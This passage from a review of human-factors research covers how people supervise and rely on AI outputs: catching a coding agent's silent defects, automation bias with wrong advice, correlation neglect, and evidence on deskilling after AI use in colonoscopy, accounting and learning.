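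Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they dealt with the defect. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were somewhat informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. A rating was useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, and finding a bug would make most people feel that they had been thorough.

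The same doubt applies to time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but they must have spent some of the extra time making the repair.

Cameras and sensors did not help much either. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across the whole group, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the defect, but among the 16 people who fixed one and missed one, the pattern was reversed. The heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference. The clearest sign was how long participants went without typing, which was 62% of the time when they resolved a defect and 43% when they missed it. An employer who used keystrokes to measure attention might well reward the reviewers who miss defects.

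Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with the tools. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so they evidently hadn't learned from using agents where the code would go wrong.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked as often as before but were better at recognizing defects. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said the results made her suspect a trap, so some of the gain may have come from learning how the experiment worked.

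A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but a single correct task afterwards may have been enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite other experiments from 2026 with similar findings. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of assertions (statements of what code should do) written by language models. Fan and colleagues linked verifying a coding assistant's output to fatigue. Some neglect is deliberate. In interviews before the main experiment, one regular user said he knew he wasn't checking and called it "more of a discipline problem" than one of awareness, so better information about the agent's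 errors would do little to help him.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Failures in these experiments are far more common than in most products. Two-thirds of the coding agent's outputs were wrong, and half of those were silently wrong. Greenlee's drivers met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds, while the driver of a real car may go for weeks without one. Given the low-prevalence effect, people at work probably catch a smaller share of errors than people in a laboratory, who also know they are being tested.

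Low stakes bias the results in the opposite direction. Mistakes in a simulator can't kill anyone, and one of the programmers said that she put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and that she would check more if the task were serious. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out, and the answer is probably different for a radiologist and for someone approving refunds.

The sessions are also short. Lee and See's theory is about trust that grows over months of good results, which 40 minutes in a simulator can't reproduce. Such a short session also can't show whether people learn over time which of a system's outputs need a second look. Most of the participants are students, who took part in 14 of Onnasch's 18 studies.

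The percentages depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. People fixed 8% of the silent defects in one coding task and 75% in another, a difference the researchers had not foreseen when they piloted the tasks. A different set of six defects might have given an average of 20% or 60% instead of 39%. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the group with constant automation and the group with changing automation in the 1993 experiment faced the same kind of malfunction.

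Jamieson and Skraaning object on more basic grounds. They doubt that data from experiments like the 18 in Onnasch's analysis can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their view may be too pessimistic for a claims reviewer, whose job is not much more complicated than a laboratory task, but it is harder to dismiss for a programmer who supervises several agents in a codebase that nobody fully understands.

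## Experiments on acting on AI advice, in the laboratory and at work

In an advice experiment, the experimenter knows the right answers and makes some recommendations wrong. Most of these studies also have a second group make the same decisions without advice, because people make mistakes on their own too. If 80% of people accept a wrong recommendation, but 60% would have given the same wrong answer anyway, the advice has misled only 20 in 100.

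*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe behaviour, unlike over-trust. A company that only counts how often its staff accept the AI's advice can't tell whether they rely on it too much or too little. If the AI is right 90% of the time, staff who reject exactly its errors, which is ideal, have the same 90% acceptance rate as staff who reject one recommendation in ten at random, which is useless.

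### Wrong advice in a flight simulator and a mammography test

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the experiment that most later ones build on, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computerized aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and students could catch its mistakes by checking the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it made omission errors, responding correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. They also made commission errors, following the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted it.

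The participants were students with little to lose, and professionals might do better. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested grade from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

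| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but there was almost no difference when it was right. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were 37 points less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. This comparison doesn't include radiologists who had no suggestion, so it doesn't show how many of these images they would have misjudged anyway. Five people are too few to say precisely how much protection experience gives.

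### Chatbots that give wrong answers

A mammography system gives a grade, but a chatbot also gives reasons, which can make a wrong answer sound well argued. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do with such answers. They used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10 cents.

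In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

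People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using her own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider it broader than automation bias, since the person stops deliberating altogether. The accuracy figures fit this description but don't prove it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so someone who typed "20 cents" after consulting it may have surrendered her judgement, or she may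 have already had that answer and seen the chatbot confirm it. People working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, so the 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than the 14-point drop in accuracy does.

Access to the chatbot helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. On these figures, people with access do better than people alone as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. This assumes that people would follow a more or less accurate chatbot equally often, which may not be true. But it suggests that people can show cognitive surrender, as measured here, and still be better off on average.

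Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed that benefit by using questions the AI would almost always get wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation, because little text online describes them and a language model is likely to make something up. Across five experiments, the 3,132 participants could always decline to answer.

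When participants were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

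The researchers chose both the questions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that failed on them, so the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% is not an estimate of AI's effect on people's accuracy in general. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People have good reason to consult an AI about films, since it is usually better informed than they are. The experiment shows that participants didn't recognize that these questions were an exception. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

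Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Correct without AI, no payment | Correct with AI, no payment | Correct without AI, payment | Correct with AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
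| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with the AI more accurate in all three experiments, and they asked for its advice less often when they had the choice, but they still did much worse than people without it. In the first experiment, a participant with the AI would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, and one without it about 8 cents. Shaw and Nave also found that paying people for correct answers and telling them which ones they had got wrong did not eliminate the effect of a faulty chatbot. Low stakes therefore explain some of the over-reliance in laboratory experiments, though behavior with ten cents at stake is weak evidence of how a radiologist behaves when a patient's health is at risk.

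Feedback may matter more than money. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Lee and See's theory holds that people learn how far to trust a system by watching it work, but they learn little this way if they can't tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule probably won't find out unless the tax office writes to her.

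The advice in these studies was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate from a product. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) gave a random subset of participants advice from a generative AI and found that it increased their overall accuracy, even though they often failed to check it enough.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse AI advice when they are paying attention and know exactly how accurate it is. Suppose a claims reviewer reads a customer's letter and thinks it makes the claim three times as likely to be valid as invalid. She also phones the garage, and the mechanic's account favours refusing the claim by five to one. Together, the evidence favours refusal by five to three. Then she sees that the AI, which has read only the letter, rates the claim three to one in favour. If she treats this as a second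 opinion, she counts the letter twice, and the odds become nine to five for paying.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues, a team led from MIT, model it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). They describe a worker by how aware she is that her evidence overlaps with the AI's and how much she trusts the AI. They show that a worker who ignores the overlap can become less accurate when the AI gets better. In the example, a weaker AI that got less out of the letter might have rated the claim only 1.5 to one in favour. The reviewer's combined odds would then have been nine to ten, and she would still have refused the claim.

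The harm isn't limited to unlucky cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who knows how accurate her own signal and the AI's signal are but wrongly treats them as independent. The AI's expected error when it works alone is:

1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's signal. Suppose both are 1 and the person's own signal is equally precise. Alone, her expected error is 1/2. With an AI whose signal is independent of hers, it falls to 1/3. But if the AI's signal duplicates hers and she treats it as new information, her expected error rises to 5/9, so she would have done better without the AI.

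Telling people to trust an accurate AI more can therefore make their decisions worse. If the reviewer had discounted the AI's odds from three to one to 1.5 to one, she would have reached the right decision for a poor reason. Kong and colleagues find that too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect in this way. They paired the same workers with different AIs, which let them estimate separately how much accuracy was lost to correlation neglect and to misjudging the AI's reliability. A company can reduce the loss from correlation neglect by giving the AI different evidence from the worker's, and the loss from misjudged reliability by helping the worker judge how reliable the AI is.

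### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better, as the economic model of effort predicts. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates, to screen 44 job applications each. They chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's score on a mathematics test.

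Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools. Their instructions accurately described the tool as right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. The recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight with the tool, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they assessed without feedback. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

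| Tool | Followed its recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters did better with the worse of the two imperfect tools, but the evidence is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was larger on a second measure, which gives more credit for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong, but its statistical significance was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). He had preregistered both measures.

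The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. However, those with the 85% tool spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI, so it is odd to describe them as having fallen asleep. It would be as accurate to say that the worse tool made people work harder. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly.

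Popular accounts have exaggerated the result. Recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those without AI, though not significantly. Yet a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Recruiters with the worse tool had an advantage over those without AI of 3.3 points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second, although Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that they learned to work with the tool and improved.

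Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the tools' descriptions differed in wording as well as percentages. The better tool was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the worse one as having performed "well" with "some mistakes", so the recruiters may have responded to the wording. They can't have learned much from practice, since over eight applications a tool that is 85% accurate makes 1.2 mistakes on average and one that is 75% accurate makes two. The worse tool's mistakes may also have been more obvious and easier to correct.

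His main objection is that the recruiters should not have been involved in the decisions. Anyone who always followed the better tool would have been right 85% of the time, while the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. A company that gave its staff a worse tool to keep them alert would improve on that 74% by at most about one percentage point, and would give up the chance to reach 85%.

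### Proctors and fabricated cheating alerts

The recruiters knew they were working with a new tool on a one-hour job. The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam that people take at home, ran an experiment with proctors who review AI alerts about possible cheating. In the experiment, reported in *When Machines Mislead*, the proctors saw fabricated alerts among the genuine ones. The researchers had planted these errors, so they could calculate the proctors' catch rate.

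At first, the proctors rejected 50% of the fabricated alerts and 9% of the genuine ones. They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but they upheld half of the false accusations. After their guidelines changed, they rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts and 13% of the genuine ones.

The proctors seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of alert apart, as well as more reluctant to uphold any alert. A standard measure of this ability converts the rejection rate for each kind to a position on a normal curve and takes the difference, which was about 1.3 before the change and 1.7 after it. If the proctors had only become more reluctant, they would have rejected more of both kinds without getting better at distinguishing them.

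Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false. Suppose 50 alerts in 1,000 are false and the proctors treat them like the fabricated ones. The new guidelines would clear about ten more innocent people and let about 38 more cheats through. An exam company might accept that, since someone falsely accused could lose a university place, but it would have to consider one false accusation as bad as nearly four missed cheats. If more than 16% of alerts were false, the change would reduce the total number of mistakes. These calculations assume that every genuine alert is correct. The system that raised them can also be wrong, in which case some of the extra rejections were justified.

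The researchers did not randomly assign proctors to the old and new guidelines. One phase followed the other, so the proctors may have improved through practice, or the second batch of fabricated alerts may have been easier to spot. A company could test the new guidelines by giving them to half of its proctors for a month and showing both halves the same fabricated alerts.

### Rejecting good advice

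The recruiters with the nearly perfect tool had been told that it was right more than 99% of the time. They still overrode it in about 15% of cases, and nearly every override was a mistake. The more experienced recruiters gained about 11 points from this tool, compared with about 17 for the others, which is consistent with Dell'Acqua's view that experienced people are more inclined to trust their own judgement.

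*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same tendency. Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, or about two correct answers for every incorrect one. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not detectably help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, a pattern called algorithm aversion. This complicates the use of seeded errors and demonstrations of failure, because a reviewer who has just seen the AI fail may overrule it when it is right.

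Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on tasks such as writing, where a person can build on what the AI produces.

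The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly concern older systems, but the recruiters and the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show the same pattern. People seem to follow bad advice and reject good advice in the same sitting because they often can't tell which is which. If so, urging them to be more sceptical, or more trusting, will reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Cognitive forcing, by contrast, is meant to improve their judgement by making them reason first.

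### When deferring to the AI is the better policy

The formula for errors that get through, given earlier, counts the AI's errors and subtracts those the reviewer corrects. It leaves out the errors she adds by changing outputs that were right. For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally costly, her review improves the results only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. The table shows how rarely she must change a correct output for her review to be worthwhile, if she corrects half of the AI's errors.

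| AI accuracy | Highest share of correct outputs she can wrongly change |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16.7% |
| 85% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

If a system is 99% accurate, a reviewer who catches half of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs does more harm than good. Few people in these experiments performed nearly that well. When the AI is more accurate and the person has nothing to add, as in the recruiters' task, Collins is right that the company should let the AI decide.

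But that task was unusually favourable to the AI. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to ignore everything except mathematical ability, and he had a test score to check each decision against. A recruiter in an ordinary job may also know that the team needs somebody who can start on Monday. The phone call in the claims example is the same kind of evidence, and a company loses it when it removes the reviewer.

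The two kinds of mistake also rarely do equal harm. If an AI system decides which patients can safely go home, sending a sick patient home is much worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. A nurse who overrules the system only to keep patients in could be wrong nine times out of ten and still do more good than harm. The company would do better to let her change decisions only in that direction than to choose full review or none.

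The accuracy figure may also be out of date or average over large differences between cases. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall could be right on 99% of routine claims but only 60% of claims in a foreign language. The sensible policy is then to defer to the AI on routine claims and have a person decide the foreign-language ones. To find such groups, a company can take a random sample of cases, establish the right answers independently, and compare the accuracy of the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together for each type of case. The sample needs to include outputs the reviewer accepted as well as those she changed, because the overrides alone can't show which errors she missed.

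## Studies of skill loss after using AI

A company must test its reviewer without the AI to compare her accuracy with the system's, but the test measures only her skill at the time. After another year of approving the AI's drafts, she may be worse at judging claims herself. She needs that ability to notice a wrong draft and to take over if the system fails.

"Deskilling" can mean three different things. A reviewer may lose her ability to judge claims well, may never acquire it because she has had the AI since her first day, or may still have it but doubt it and wait for the AI's answer. To show a loss, researchers need to know how well people did the task before they had the AI. To show that people never learned the skill, they need a comparison group that learned without the AI. Lost confidence is the hardest to show, because people who would rather hand the task over have to attempt it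 themselves and do it well.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen and was used on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).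 The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had the skill before the AI was introduced.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been able to wait may have been less likely to have adenomas. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment couldn't correct for every difference between the patients. The study also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

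The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. But a change in the patients could also have lowered the detection rates with and without AI.

Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it had been highest before AI (39.7%), and by less at the two centres where it had been lowest. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

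Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They meant to rule out a general drift in performance, but the argument also counts against skill loss. A change in attention fits the timing better. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively without them, and an earlier experiment cited in the paper found that doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. The researchers have since called their study hypothesis-generating, in reply to letters such as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which shares the paper's title.

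### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
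|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, mostly because the better ones did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did 25 or fewer each in that phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

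The result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they would not have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The skill loss could therefore be real but temporary.

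However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found that doctors who kept using AI did not get worse at finding adenomas without it. A single centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the installation kept improving. Over three years, doctors may also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the AI system.

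The studies give little reason to think that using AI for a few months permanently damages experienced doctors' ability to find adenomas. They don't show whether these doctors do worse on days when the AI is off.

### An accounting firm that had to relearn its work

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a firm whose accountants clearly could no longer do the work. According to the researchers' account in The Conversation, the firm had used software for much of its fixed-asset accounting, which covers assets such as buildings and machinery. The software tracked how much value each asset lost every year and produced the reports for tax and other purposes. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

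The software worked almost flawlessly, and the accountants gradually stopped following what it did. They also stopped keeping up with tax law, since the vendor built the changes into the software, and they no longer checked the reports before sending them out. Then the firm dropped the software, and the accountants prepared the reports by hand. Nobody at the firm realized the accountants had lost the skill until a client found errors. The firm had to hire the software's vendor to correct the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work.

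Each kind of neglect made the others harder to notice. An accountant who doesn't know about a new tax rule can't see that a report breaks it, and if she never opens the report, she doesn't find out that she no longer understands it. The firm could see that its reports were correct, but their accuracy reflected the software's ability rather than the accountants'. Testing the staff on a few old cases before cancelling the software would probably have exposed the problem.

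A case study of one firm can't show how often such losses happen. This one also mixes different kinds of loss. The accountants probably struggled partly because tax rules had changed since they last did the work, and practice alone wouldn't have taught them the new ones. Some staff may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task. The manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble.

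### Learning with an AI at hand

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, according to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). A version that acted more like a tutor caused part of the same harm.

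In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, as fast as they could. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

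The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), with the largest gap in the questions about bugs. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

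Shen and Tamkin also used the screen recordings to sort the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in three patterns and between 24% and 39% in the other three. People in the high-scoring patterns asked for explanations as well as code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. The best group had the AI generate the code first and then worked to understand it. Those who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Heavy use didn't always save time, though, because the slowest group also relied heavily on the AI, taking 31 minutes and getting the lowest score.

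The differences between patterns of AI use are less certain than the difference between having AI and not having it. Only 26 people had the AI, or about four per pattern, and they chose how to use it. The programmers who asked why the code works might have learned the library anyway. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask for them.

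The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it also didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework had lasting deficits.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against using school or employer records to estimate AI's effect on skills by comparing what people produce with AI and what they can do alone. In its pilot data, students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, and students may well have scored lower on exams before AI existed.

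### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials to find out whether people who have just used AI keep trying without it. Participants solved problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

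The table shows how people did on those last three problems. The figures for attempted problems come from dividing the share solved by the share not skipped.

| Trial | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | Had AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | Had AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
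| Reading (168 people) | Had AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second trial, they used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant in that trial, though it was in the reading trial.

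In the second trial, 61% of the people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without it, although both had worked unaided. This is probably because people who ignore an available shortcut are more diligent to begin with. The same may be true of those who ask for hints, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful.

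Most adults learned fractions at school, so these participants already had the skill, and 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased it. The deficit may be mostly missed practice, since the group without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and anyone who copied the answers had not. In a real job such as programming, missing a little practice every day could still add up over a year.

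Skipping problems is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring lost confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. The second explanation is about patience rather than confidence. Participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI and were paid the same either way. Requiring an answer to every problem would have shown how often people could solve the ones they would otherwise have skipped. Surveys ask people directly about their effort and confidence, but the answers may not match what people can do.

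### Telling a lasting decline from a short adjustment

A single test after the AI is gone can't show whether a decline will last. Suppose two doctors' detection rates both fall from 28% to 22% when they lose the AI. One is back at 28% after a week, and the other is still at 22% six months later. If researchers tested them only on the first day without the AI, the two would look the same.

How a person recovers would help show why she did worse without AI. If she had just got used to the AI looking for her, she should improve almost as soon as she remembers that it is off. If she is out of practice, she should improve over days or weeks, and faster than a beginner would. If the rules have changed or she never learned the task, she will probably stay at the same level until somebody teaches her. Researchers would need to test people several times over months and compare them with a randomly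 chosen group who had worked without AI throughout. None of the colonoscopy studies did this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects they found last even a few hours.

Such a study would also have to be large. If a doctor's true detection rate stays at 25% and she does 100 colonoscopies before AI and 100 after, her measured rate will still change by six points or more about a third of the time by chance. The Polish doctors did fewer, averaging 42 colonoscopies each before AI and 34 after. A hospital therefore can't tell from a few months of records which of its doctors have lost skill.

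Evidence also comes from cases where people suddenly lost access to AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study 36,000 users of GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, in this study, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after losing access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. That would be surprising if many beginners had come to depend on ChatGPT. However, the ban came in 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few people could have lost much skill by using it.

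The accountants' loss was reversible, since they relearned the work, but by then the client already had the wrong reports. How much reversibility helps depends on how quickly a person has to take over. An accountant may have a month to refresh her knowledge, but a driver has only a few seconds, so a skill that would come back after a week's practice is no use to him. Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning and measured what people did next, so their test is more relevant to sudden takeovers than to lasting decline.

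### When a lost skill no longer matters

People have long given up skills to machines, often rightly. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the colonoscopy result as "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the work of spotting growths to the AI can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

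Losing access to the AI is the easiest of these to plan for. If the software fails but the work can wait or a second system can do it, nobody needs to be able to do it by hand. The accounting firm could have bought a replacement before it cancelled the old software.

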